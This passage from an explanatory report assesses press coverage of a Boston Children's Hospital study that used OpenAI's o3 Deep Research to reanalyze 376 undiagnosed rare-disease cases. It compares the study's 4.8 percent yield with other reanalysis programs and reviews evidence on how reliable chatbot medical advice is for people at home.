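Anthony wrote that the researchers took the genetic data of "18 pediatric patients" and reviewed it with AI, "cracking cases that stumped doctors for years". In fact, the team reviewed the data of 376 patients and diagnosed 18 of them, a yield of almost 5 percent. Anthony did note that the number of new diagnoses was small, but the article mentions neither the 376 patients nor the yield, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the method had worked every time.

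The local station WOAY did better with the same material. Its short item, *Researchers utilize AI to help diagnose 18 children*, credited to ABC News, mentions that there were hundreds of unsolved cases and that "about one in 20" received a diagnosis.

The Independent's five-point summary gives both 376 and "nearly five per cent" but misstates what the percentage measures. It says the model identified "nearly five per cent of new diagnoses", when the figure is the share of all cases that ended in a diagnosis. LabMedica, a trade publication for laboratories, made a similar mistake by calling the result a "4.8% increase", although there was no earlier figure to compare it with. LabMedica otherwise gave more of the data than most outlets, including the yield for each group and the tests on solved cases.

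Spichak reported the figures of 18 and 376 correctly but chose a flattering result from the earlier tests. The article says the model eventually got every answer right in a set of 20 solved cases. It omits the neuromuscular set, where the model was right in 79 percent of cases.

### Were the patients children?

NBC, The Independent and People all used "18 children" in their headlines, and iHeart used "18 kids". This is mostly reasonable as a description of the patients when they first became ill or entered the research, but it is often wrong about the people who received the news. Benton was in her late twenties. Two of the 18 had died suddenly, so only their families could receive an answer.

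Anthony described the patients best, as "pediatric patients -- many now adults". iHeart reported that two of the children had died, but it called the "early psychosis" group "early childhood psychosis". OpenAI describes that group as children and adolescents, and psychosis in a teenager differs from psychosis in a small child.

The opening of The Independent's longer article, which the forum Healthcare Information For All shared with its members, suggests that AI "might actually save lives". The researchers have not shown this. They did not measure changes in patients' care, Benton's disease has no cure, and a diagnosis came too late for the two children who had died. An earlier diagnosis can save a life when a treatment exists, but showing that AI saves lives this way would require evidence from other patients.

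### An old model described as new

Anthony called the AI "newly developed" and the team's own model. The AI was o3 Deep Research, a product anyone could use. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, 14 months before the paper came out, and The Independent's summary gives the correct release date. In the invitation to its public discussion of the study, OpenAI describes the system as a "publicly available research version of ChatGPT".

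The mistake changes how readers understand the study. The hospital and OpenAI used a general product rather than building a special model, so other hospitals would not have to wait for access to one. They would, however, find it hard to copy the prepared data, the prompt and the expert review. The mistake also makes the result look like a measure of the newest AI, although by June 2026 OpenAI itself was pointing to newer models that the team had not tested.

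Feedbagel made the error worse by describing a model "developed by OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital". Another summary on the same website correctly describes the researchers as using "off-the-shelf AI tools". Spichak named o3 Deep Research and called it publicly accessible, but also wrote that the hospital's model "was developed using" it, which implies a second model. Spichak's article also says the model improved rapidly during the tests, although the change the researchers describe was to the prompt.

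### Kyra Benton's age

In iHeart's article, Benton recalls that the Manton Center called "about a week before my 20th birthday". The unofficial copy of NBC's report has the same age. OpenAI wrote that it was her 28th birthday, and Anthony gave her age as 28 in June 2026.

Benton was almost certainly 28. Her symptoms began when she was nine, and both Anthony and OpenAI describe nearly two decades without a diagnosis, which would be impossible if she were 20. The wrong age appears in both the copy and iHeart's rewrite, so it probably came from NBC's original text, perhaps as a mishearing of "28th".

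Anthony defined myofibrillar myopathy as a group of disorders and reported that only 60 cases had ever been published. The figure comes from CureMFM13, a charity named for type 13 of the disease, so it probably covers only that type.

### What ABC and NBC did well

Despite its faults, Anthony's article has the best account of the study's limits in the general press. It explains that the researchers looked back at existing cases, so they could not show that the tool would work the same way in real time. It also lists what they did not measure, including time saved, costs and changes in care. That list should keep readers from taking the article's figure of six to 10 minutes per case as proof of time saved.

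Anthony also made clear that a certified laboratory had confirmed every diagnosis before the families were told. A reader of the ABC article would understand who was responsible for the diagnoses but would not have a clear idea of how often the method worked.

NBC reported both, and it was the only general news outlet to ask experts from outside the study, Adam Rodman and Chunhua Weng, for their opinion. iHeart also quoted them, but it took the quotes from NBC. Nearly all the independent judgment in the June coverage therefore came from these two people.

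### Coverage in other countries

Outside the United States, The Independent did the most to spread the story. Yahoo News Canada carried its headline, and its summary appeared on Newswav, a news app that shows Malaysian time. In South Korea, the Korea Biomedical Review ran a column calling AI a "force multiplier" against rare diseases.

Greek news outlets do not seem to have covered the study. The English-language site of the newspaper To Vima carried a later Wall Street Journal article on AI and rare diseases, but the article does not mention the Boston research. It begins with a mother in New York who uploaded a photograph of her son to Face2Gene, a facial-analysis app designed for health professionals. The app suggested a rare growth disorder, and genetic testing confirmed that both she and her son had it. The article gives more attention to patients who start the search themselves, while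 NBC and ABC focused on specialists using a new tool. It includes a similar warning from Xiao Peng, a clinical geneticist who helped confirm the family's diagnoses. She said that these tools still make mistakes and are better at producing leads than at making diagnoses.

### How independent was the coverage?

The most widely repeated phrase, "total game changer", came from Catherine Brownstein, a co-author of the paper. Anthony identified her as one of the study's lead researchers. iHeart gave her title at the Manton Center but did not mention that she had worked on the study. It also linked her words to the NEJM AI paper, although she had said them to NBC. The Independent's summary used the phrase without attributing it to anyone, so an author's praise for her own work reads like a general verdict.

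News outlets also left out parts of OpenAI's role in the research. In its announcement, the company named researchers from the hospital, Harvard and OpenAI. Çelebi and TechBriefly both opened with researchers from Boston Children's and Harvard who used OpenAI's model, which makes it look as if OpenAI only supplied the model. Anthony named OpenAI's researchers, but Anthony, Spichak and iHeart did not mention that the company had helped support the study, which OpenAI states openly.

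iHeart and TechBriefly quoted remarks by John Brownstein, the hospital's chief innovation officer, that seemed to be about the study but came from an OpenAI customer story published three weeks before the paper. The remarks are relevant because he was talking about rare-disease diagnosis at the hospital, but they are a client's comments in OpenAI's marketing material.

OpenAI's announcement was more careful than many headlines, and the trade publications that stayed close to it kept the distinction between a lead and a diagnosis, so relying on OpenAI did not always make coverage less accurate. But the announcement did not include an outsider's opinion or establish whether specialists with cheaper software would have found the same variants.

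## Is a yield of about 5 percent better than other ways of reopening old cases?

The published figures do not show that a yield of about 5 percent is better. Large programs that reopened old cases without a language model have diagnosed between about 2 and 13 percent of them. Open-source software that applies fixed rules reached 5.1 percent in a group of patients more than 12 times as large as the one in Boston. If the Boston method is a "total game changer", as Catherine Brownstein said, it must be for some reason other than its yield. It might save specialists work or find diagnoses that cheaper tools would have missed, but the researchers measured neither.

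### How precise is 4.8 percent?

The 95 percent confidence interval for the yield runs from 2.9 to 7.5 percent. True rates at those two limits would give, on average, about 11 and 28 diagnoses in 376 cases.

Without the seven rediscoveries, the yield falls to 2.9 percent, with an interval from about 1.5 to 5.2 percent. This lower figure is more useful to a hospital estimating how many families will learn something new. The higher figure is better for judging whether the model can recognize the cause of a disease. However, if the laboratory that made the original diagnosis had posted the variant to ClinVar, the model may have received that laboratory's conclusion about it along with the patient's data.

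Percentages from small groups, such as the early psychosis cases, are very imprecise. *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients* reports two diagnoses among 48 children. That is 4.2 percent, close to the Boston figure, but the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 14.3 percent, so the true yield could be close to zero or as high as one case in seven.

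Confidence intervals account only for chance, not for differences between hospitals' patients, which probably explain much of the variation in published yields.

### Why yields differ between studies

*Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reanalysis studies with yields from 2 to 31 percent. Yields vary this widely as much because the studies had different patients as because they used different methods.

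The yield depends heavily on the mix of diseases. If the Boston team had studied 200 more neurodevelopmental cases instead of the 200 sudden deaths, and had solved them at the same 10 percent rate as the first 100, it would have made 36 diagnoses. The reported yield would then have been 9.6 percent with the same model and prompt.

The time since the last analysis also matters, and some of the clearest evidence comes from a separate program at Boston Children's that does not use a language model. Rockowitz and colleagues trained a neural network on variants that laboratories had reported in earlier patients. The network gives each new variant a score from 0 to 1. A specialist examines every variant that scores at least 0.5, and a second specialist checks those that remain after the first review. In a pilot with 2,144 patients, the network flagged 310 variants. The reviewers kept 45 of them,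 in 42 patients, and sent these to the treating clinicians.

The share of patients with a promising variant rose with the age of the test:

| When the patient was first tested | Patients reanalyzed | Patients with a promising variant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or later | 606 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 2021 to 2022 | 825 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to 2020 | 208 | 4 | 1.9% |
| Claritas Genomics patients, mostly 2015 to 2017 | 505 | 22 | 4.4% |

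The last row needs some caution because Claritas, a laboratory that has since closed, did not give the hospital its earlier findings in a usable format, and it may already have found a few of these variants. Still, the rate was about six times as high in the oldest group as in the newest. Some of the Manton Center's data are 10 or 15 years old, and on this evidence almost any competent reanalysis of them should produce some diagnoses.

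Studies also define a diagnosis differently. In the hospital's pilot, clinicians thought that 33 of the 42 patients had a variant very likely to explain their disease. When the paper came out, only one had received a laboratory report of a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, and 15 cases were still in progress. *Diagnostic Yield of Comprehensive Reanalysis After Nondiagnostic Short-Read Genome Sequencing in Infants*, which covers babies with unexplained epilepsy, includes variants of uncertain significance in its yield if clinicians considered them diagnostic. Jaech and colleagues used a stricter standard, so their yield of 4.8 percent is lower than it would be under looser rules.

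Rediscoveries have the opposite effect, but they are not unique to the language model. In the hospital's pilot, research teams already knew about the variant in five of the 33 patients.

### Reanalysis without a language model

The highest yield from a large program comes from Solve-RD, a European research consortium. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,004 families whom local clinics and research groups had failed to diagnose. More than 300 clinicians and scientists collected the original sequencing data, reprocessed them with current software and searched known disease genes for suspicious variants. Specialists in each group of diseases then reviewed about nine variants per patient, which took 43 minutes on average.

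This search led to diagnoses for 506 families, or 8.4 percent. Meanwhile, local experts kept working on cases that interested them and solved another 249, bringing the total to 12.6 percent.

The search found 461 small variants that explained a patient's disease, 394 of them in genes that experts had already linked to disease when the families' data arrived. One girl's doctors had suspected Rett syndrome, a severe neurological disorder, and in 2014 they looked closely at the right gene, *MECP2*. They missed the variant because the software had compared her DNA with a less relevant version of the gene, in which the variant fell in a noncoding stretch. In the version that is active in the brain, the variant cuts the protein short. Solve-RD found the variant in the same data almost eight years later.

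Solve-RD needed a great deal of expert labor. Talos, an Australian-led tool, was built to reduce the labor that reanalysis requires. It uses automatic rules to check a patient's stored variants against two public databases that experts update continually: PanelApp Australia for links between genes and diseases, and ClinVar for individual variants. It then removes variants that do not fit the family's pattern of inheritance and, where the data allow, the patient's symptoms. When it runs again a month later, it returns only the variants whose evidence has changed.

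*Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026), published in Nature Medicine the same month as the Boston paper, reports that Talos led to 241 diagnoses among 4,735 people who had remained undiagnosed after testing, a yield of 5.1 percent. About a third came from newly discovered links between a gene and a disease, and 22 percent from new evidence about a specific variant. The other 45 percent came from better analysis, including searches for types of variant that the first laboratory had not examined.

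Microsoft helped develop the tool, and its account, *Talos*, adds that accredited laboratories confirmed every likely cause as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, which is close to the Boston standard. Most patients had no sequencing data from their parents, which makes interpretation harder.

Talos also produces few variants to review and costs little to run. In tests on families with data from both parents, it returned a median of 1.3 variants per family, compared with the two to six per case that Alan Beggs recalled from the language model. Preparing 1,000 genomes cost about $11, according to Microsoft, and each monthly run cost a few cents per group of patients. VCGS's *Automated reanalysis using Talos* describes monthly reanalysis for an Australian clinical laboratory's eligible undiagnosed patients, going back to 2019.

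A third tool, the older Exomiser, ranks variants by how rare they are, how harmful software predicts they are and how closely the patient's symptoms match what researchers know about the gene. Vestito, Jacobsen and colleagues used it on 24,015 unsolved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a national program in England (*Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser*, 2024). Strict filters left 725 candidates in total, and clinical scientists accepted 463 of these as diagnoses, a yield of 1.9 percent.

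That figure is low partly because of choices the team made. It excluded variants that clinicians had already considered and rejected, even if newer evidence might have changed the verdict, and it left out large deletions and most noncoding DNA. Vestito and colleagues suspect the main reason was the range of patients, since the project recruited people with many conditions that may not have a single-gene cause. The same could be true of Boston's sudden-death group.

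*Recommendations for next generation sequencing data reanalysis of unsolved cases*, by Dai, Honda and colleagues, pooled 29 smaller studies. Their average yield was 10 percent (confidence interval 6 to 13 percent) after a median of about two years, according to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, a survey of Australian genetics services.

| Study | Cases | Earlier review | Method | Yield |
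|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaech and colleagues | 376 | Many analyzed several times, some not for years | o3 Deep Research, then specialist review | 4.8%, or 2.9% without rediscoveries |
| Laurie and colleagues | 6,004 families | Local clinics or research groups | New processing of raw data, gene lists, expert panels | 8.4%, or 12.6% with local experts' own diagnoses |
| Microsoft | 4,735 | Research studies and one diagnostic laboratory | Talos | 5.1% |
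| Vestito and colleagues | 24,015 | National analysis, 2016 to 2019 | Exomiser with strict filters | 1.9% |
| Rockowitz and colleagues | 2,144 | Clinical laboratory | Neural network, then two reviews | 2.0% with a promising variant, most not yet confirmed |
| Dai and colleagues | 29 studies | Varied | Varied | 10% |

The language model's 18 diagnoses from 376 cases are an ordinary result compared with other ways of reopening old cases. At the rate Talos achieved, 376 cases would produce about 19 diagnoses. At the rate of Solve-RD's systematic search they would produce about 32, and at the Exomiser project's rate about seven.

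The pooled average of 10 percent is probably too high a benchmark. The large programs in the table mostly fall below it, and small studies often focus on diseases where a genetic cause is likely. Researchers may also be more inclined to publish a reanalysis that produced diagnoses.

### Comparing similar patients

A fairer comparison uses patients with similar conditions, and two groups in Solve-RD roughly match groups in Boston. Solve-RD's systematic search found diagnoses for 8.5 percent of families with neurodevelopmental disorders and malformation syndromes, compared with 10 percent of Boston's neurodevelopmental cases. For neuromuscular disease, the figures were 6.3 percent in Solve-RD and 6.6 percent in Boston.

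At Solve-RD's rates, the 161 Boston patients in these two groups would be expected to receive about 12 diagnoses. The Boston team made 14. A difference of two could easily be due to chance, and some of the 14 may be rediscoveries.

Neither study had clearly better data. Solve-RD had DNA from the patient alone for about two-thirds of its families, while most Boston cases included both parents. But Solve-RD searched systematically for large deletions, repeat expansions and other changes, which the Boston researchers did not do. Those changes accounted for 87 of its 506 diagnosed families. With small variants alone, its overall yield would have been 7 percent.

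Other figures for these diseases are similar or a little higher. *Genetic testing for diagnosing neurodevelopmental disorders and epilepsy*, which pools earlier studies, found that reanalysis added about 10 percent. *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* gives 11.6 percent for Solve-RD's neurological and neuromuscular families, but that total includes the cases that local experts solved on their own. The systematic search alone yielded 8.9 percent.

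It is harder to find a comparison for the sudden-death group. *Re-analysis of whole-exome sequencing data uncovers novel diagnostic variants* describes a reanalysis with commercial AI software that was not a language model. The reanalysis raised the yield by 10 percent, but that figure combines sudden deaths with living patients with unexplained diseases, so it does not show whether 1 percent is a poor result for children who died without earlier symptoms.

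### What other language-model studies add

Unlike the Boston study, the study of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network that Vanderbilt University Medical Center described includes a figure for human review of the same patients. The researchers gave two language models summaries for 90 patients whom the network had eventually diagnosed. The network prepares these summaries when patients apply, and they cover symptoms, family history and earlier tests. The researchers asked the models to list possible conditions for each patient, and doctors then checked the lists against the final diagnoses.

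GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 13.3 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in 10 percent. The earlier clinical review had succeeded in 5.6 percent. GPT-4o took five seconds and cost three cents per case.

Vanderbilt's 13.3 percent and Boston's 4.8 percent measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that the older model did better. Every patient in the Vanderbilt study had a diagnosis that could be found, and the model succeeded if it included that diagnosis in a list of possibilities. Many of the Boston patients may have had no findable answer, and a suggestion counted only after a laboratory had confirmed it.

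The study also does not prove that the models were better than doctors. The gap between GPT-4o and the clinical review is seven patients. The network made these diagnoses between 2016 and 2024, and a doctor who read a summary in 2017 could not have known about a disease that researchers described in 2020, while a later model could have been trained on that research. The Boston results have the same problem, because the effects of better reasoning and newer knowledge can't be separated.

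GPT-4o and Llama also answered from a clinical summary, without the literature search and variant table that o3 Deep Research had. Comparing their results with o3's therefore doesn't measure how much language models improved between 2024 and 2025.

All three models are now old. The Boston team did not test newer ones. OpenAI names GPT-Rosalind as one of them, a life sciences model that works on questions such as how a variant changes a protein. A newer model would probably do better with the same material, but better reasoning can do little if the sequencer missed a variant or an analyst's filter removed it without a trace. Because the 376 cases are already prepared, running them through a current model would be an easy way to find out how many diagnoses o3 overlooked.

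Researchers have also found that language models favor well-studied genes and may change their answer when the same candidates appear in a different order. Talos uses fixed rules and always gives the same answer for the same data, so a laboratory that sees a new result knows that the evidence has changed.

### The comparison that is missing

The Boston researchers gave old cases to a language model and also had specialists review them again with current knowledge. To separate the effects of these two changes, they would have needed a control arm in which other analysts or existing software reanalyzed the same 376 cases without the model.

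The known details of the 18 diagnoses suggest that older tools would have found many of them. A simple search can find the variants that public databases already listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes such a search in an earlier stage of Solve-RD. The search covered 4,411 undiagnosed cases, returned an average of 1.45 variants per case and had solved 120 cases, or 2.7 percent, by the time the paper appeared.

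Programs that search the raw sequencing data directly for missing stretches of DNA might also have found the 22q11.2 deletion that the model inferred from poor-quality data. In Solve-RD, deletions and duplications of this general kind explained the disease in 44 patients.

The language model has an advantage in other cases. Kyra Benton's variant in *HSPB8* did not quite match the gene's best-known disorder, and a program that requires a close match with the symptoms might have discarded it. Human experts make this mistake too. Laurie and colleagues found 70 variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic but that earlier analysts had set aside because the patient's symptoms did not seem to fit. Another 207 were not in ClinVar, and specialists had to judge them from other evidence. Talos is weak in this area, since some of the diagnoses it missed in testing involved variants without ClinVar support.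 A model that can find an obscure case report and give reasons why an unusual patient fits it could help.

Speed is a less convincing advantage. A language model can read a paper on the day it appears, before anyone has entered the finding in a database. But Talos took an average of 32 days to get from new evidence in a public database to a patient's diagnosis. A few weeks make little difference to someone who has waited 15 years, although a finding can take longer than that to reach a database.

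The language model could be worth using even if it does not outperform the older software. Microsoft reports that Talos and Exomiser found different variants and recommends using them together. A hospital could run both at little cost and give the language model only the cases that remain. The model's value would then depend on how many diagnoses it adds, and nobody knows whether that would be most of the 18 or only two or three.

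A check from Solve-RD suggests an inexpensive way to get a first estimate. Laurie and colleagues tested whether the project's systematic search would have found the variants that local experts had already found on their own, and it would have done so in 114 of the 147 cases they could assess. The Boston team could similarly run Talos and Exomiser on its 376 cases, without recruiting more patients, and count how many of the 18 diagnoses they find. It should also count any diagnoses that the software finds and the model missed.

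With so few diagnoses, even this check might not show which method is better. Suppose the software found 14 of the 18 and nothing else, leaving the model ahead by four diagnoses to none. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. A lead of six to none would be stronger evidence, because chance would produce it only about one time in 32.

### Were these cases unusually hard?

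One argument for the Boston result is that a 5 percent yield means more there than elsewhere because specialists had already reviewed these cases many times. OpenAI argues along these lines, saying that similar studies of heavily reviewed cases report single-digit gains, and that higher yields usually come from studies that include new cases or well-known disorders that only needed genetic confirmation.

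This is broadly right about the large programs, and it is a good reason not to expect the Boston team to match the pooled average of 10 percent. But Solve-RD is an exception. Its families had also been through expert centers, and the consortium still reached 12.6 percent when it counted the cases that local specialists solved. The other programs' patients had been reviewed before too, since every patient in the table had already had at least one analysis that failed.

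When earlier reviews took place also matters more than how many there were. For cases that the Manton Center had not reopened for years, the fair comparison is with old Claritas cases, where the hospital's own neural network and reviewers found a promising variant in 4.4 percent. Laboratories have not yet confirmed most of those variants.

The argument that these cases were difficult is much stronger for patients whose cases several teams had studied recently with modern databases. Even a 2 or 3 percent yield among such patients would be remarkable, but OpenAI's account does not break down the results by the date of the last review.

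Laurie and colleagues advise other programs to start with the cases that experts analyzed longest ago. That is sensible for a hospital that wants to help as many families as it can, but it also means that any new tool will tend to look better in its first round than it really is. With Talos, 92 percent of the diagnoses came from the first pass through each group of patients.

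## What does the result say about asking a chatbot for medical advice at home?

The result provides very little evidence about home use, although the model was a public product. In Boston, geneticists chose the model's input, rejected its wrong answers and sent the promising ones to a laboratory. Someone who types symptoms into a phone has none of that help, and trials suggest that this help matters a great deal. In a British trial, three chatbots identified 95 percent of conditions on their own, but people who used them on the same cases identified only about a third. Those chatbots are now old, and there is little evidence on how well people do with current ones.

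### How many people ask

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about healthcare in January 2026, and that their questions made up over 5 percent of all messages. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, reports more than 230 million people a week. These are the company's own counts, and they cover questions about insurance and healthy habits as well as symptoms.

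KFF (2026), a US health research organization, polled 2,480 adults in May and found that 29 percent used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17 percent two years earlier. Health care providers are still a much more common source. In a Pew Research Center survey that PBS cites, about 85 percent of adults said they got health information from providers at least sometimes, compared with about 20 percent for chatbots.

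Many people act on the answer without checking it. About 42 percent of those who had asked AI about their physical health never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* cites a West Health and Gallup survey estimate that 14 million Americans had skipped seeing a provider because of something AI told them. Some people have few alternatives. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), about one in five users gave the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason for asking a chatbot.

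### The two uses step by step

| Step | The Boston study | A chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the facts? | Specialists, working from clinical records | The patient, who may not know which symptoms matter |
| What data go in? | Coded symptoms and a filtered table of variants, usually with data from both parents | A description in everyday words, sometimes with test results or medical records |
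| What is the question? | Which molecular cause is most plausible, and what is the evidence? | Anything, from "what do I have?" to "can this wait until Monday?" |
| Who judges the answer? | At least two team members, using the ACMG/AMP criteria | The patient |
| What test follows? | Confirmation in a CLIA-certified laboratory | None, unless the patient persuades a doctor to order one |
| Who is accountable? | The physicians who make the diagnosis | Unclear |

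Patients can now give ChatGPT better data. Since July 2026, people in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). This will fill some gaps, but medical records are often incomplete. Seven of the 18 Boston diagnoses were missing from the record that the hospital's own researchers reviewed.

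Judging the answer is the harder problem, at least for rare diseases. In 358 of the 376 cases, the model's report did not lead to a confirmed diagnosis. The Boston team could reject a weak candidate by checking how common the variant was or how well the sequencing data supported it. A family reading the same report at home would see a detailed argument, with citations, for a gene that probably had nothing to do with the disease.

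The model's confidence score would not protect people at home from wrong answers. OpenAI reports that on the solved cases, the minimum score averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for wrong or unknown ones. But it adds that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 does not mean an 85 percent chance of being right.

A confidence score that works well when most cases have an answer works much less well when few do. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a high score to 90 percent of its right answers and 10 percent of its wrong ones. If it is right in 80 of 100 cases, 72 right answers and two wrong ones get high scores, so nearly all the high-scoring answers are right. If it is right in only five of 100 cases, which is about the rate among Boston's unsolved patients, four or five right answers and nine or ten wrong ones get high scores, so about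 two-thirds of the high-scoring answers are wrong.

If a diagnosis from the study turned out to be wrong, the patient would know which physicians to ask about it. Chatbot companies try to give a professional the same role. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that its policy treats medical diagnosis as a high-risk use and requires a qualified professional to review the result. But no professional is present when someone at home asks a chatbot about a rash. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had given dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

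### Do OpenAI's two messages fit together?

OpenAI wrote that the study is "not evidence that patients, clinicians, or customers should use OpenAI models" for diagnosis. But Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's head of health, used the study to point people to the ChatGPT "in their pocket".

The two statements are compatible if Alexander meant uses other than diagnosis, such as making sense of a test result or preparing for an appointment, both of which OpenAI promotes elsewhere. But she was talking about a study of diagnosis, and a reader who has just learned that the software found what doctors had missed will probably take her remark as encouragement to use a chatbot for diagnosis.

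Her remark is partly right, since the study used a product that the public could also use, but most people did not have that version. On June 18, the day the paper and the disclaimer came out, OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.5 Instant would give more people better health answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that all free users can use this model, within limits. It is newer than o3 and may well be better at everyday questions, but the Boston team did not test it on the 376 cases.

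The disclaimer describes the evidence more accurately than Alexander's remark. It presumably also protects the company legally, which may be why it is so broad. The warning not to treat the study as a reason to diagnose with OpenAI's models applies even to clinicians, although clinicians used one successfully in the study. That makes sense if "diagnose" means accepting the model's answer, because in Boston the model only produced leads.

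### What happened when ordinary people used chatbots

The most direct test of home use is a randomized trial that Andrew Bean of Oxford University and others published in Nature Medicine. Lin, a family physician, summarizes the design and results in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The researchers wrote ten detailed medical scenarios and gave them to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, who had to identify the condition and decide what to do about it. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever source they normally would, typically a search engine. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Chatbots Don’t Improve Patient Decisions*, and all three models date from 2024.

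| | Right condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario by researchers | 95% | 56% |
| Participant talking to the chatbot | 34% | 44% |

Participants with a chatbot did no better than those without one. Chatbot users often left out information the chatbot needed, and small changes in wording could change the advice completely. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes two participants who had the same scenario, which involved a life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency room immediately. The other did not use that phrase and was told to take aspirin and stay home.

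Bean's explanation is that people don't know what to tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient wouldn't think to mention. The Boston study resembles the top row of the table, because experts gave the model a complete and well-organized case. The bottom row suggests how much accuracy can drop without that input.

Even with a complete description of the scenario, the chatbots recommended the right course of action only a little more than half the time. For someone at home, deciding what to do is often more urgent than knowing the name of the disease.

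The trial models home use imperfectly because participants were reading about an imaginary illness. People who are really ill can tell a chatbot how they feel when it asks, though they may also be frightened or confused. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT and said it had since corrected some of the problems.

Another experiment, which the Inquirer describes, also suggests that missing information causes many of the errors. Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham and colleagues gave 21 models 29 cases based on a standard medical reference book and revealed the information in stages. At the early stage, when a doctor would still be considering several possibilities, the models settled on an answer too soon and got it wrong 80 percent of the time. They did well once they had more complete information. The team ran these tests during 2025, so some of the models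 were new when the Boston researchers were working with o3.

People's real questions can be much shorter than any of these cases. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in late 2024 on 222 common searches, such as "How do you fix numbness?" and "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?", with nothing added. A physician rated every answer. Depending on the chatbot, 22 percent (Claude) to 43 percent (Llama) of answers had some problem, and 5 to 13 percent could harm a patient. One recurring fault was answering without first asking about the patient's history.

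Rare diseases add another difficulty, because there may be only a handful of papers on a condition. In 2024, researchers invented an eye disorder called "bixonimania" and put fake studies of it online, one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disorder to users as real. A false paper about a common disease would be one among thousands of sound ones, but with a very rare disease it might be half of what the chatbot finds, and the user is unlikely to read the original.

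### Can ChatGPT recognize an emergency?

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which invited users to upload their medical records and data from health apps. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues soon tested how well it judged the urgency of medical cases, in a study also published in Nature Medicine. According to Lin, they wrote 60 short cases in 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 variations, which produced 960 answers. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was.

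ChatGPT Health did well with cases of medium urgency and badly at both extremes. It recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65 percent of the non-urgent cases and less urgent care than necessary in 52 percent of the emergencies. It sometimes told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, to seek care in 24 to 48 hours. It was also less likely to offer crisis help to suicidal users who had a method in mind than to those who did not, although users with a method are at higher risk.

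OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people use the product. Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm, reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT Health is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. Ramaswamy's team allowed only one message and told the chatbot to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

A later study gives this objection considerable support. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the 52 percent comes from only four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. Each case had 16 variations, which produced 64 answers in total, and 33 of them were not urgent enough. Of those 33, 28 were about asthma and five were about ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health therefore sent the ketoacidosis patients to the emergency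 department in 27 of 32 answers, or 84 percent, although Lin and Riddle both used ketoacidosis as an example of its failures.

A physician who reviewed some of the results for Fraile Navarro's team also doubted that the asthma cases were clear emergencies. This was one doctor's opinion, but it applies to most of the errors behind the headline figure.

The team then put the same four cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing only the format:

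| Format | Emergencies judged not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original test, with a choice of A, B, C or D and no questions allowed | 17% |
| Patient's own style of writing, free answer | 50% |
| Patient's own style of writing, one-letter answer | 21% |

The free answers scored worst because most were conditional. For one of the ketoacidosis cases, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scoring system had no category for such a plan and counted it as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

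That advice is reasonable for a patient who follows it. A hospital nurse who gave it would wait for the reading, but a chatbot depends on the patient to take the measurement, understand the number and write back. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ended every conversation after the first reply, and they could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia. So the 52 percent is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but there is no good estimate to replace it.

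Newer models may not automatically give better advice about when to seek care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compares 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care 78 percent of the time, and the later models showed no overall improvement. They were only slightly more accurate than laypeople. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

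### What trials with real patients have tested

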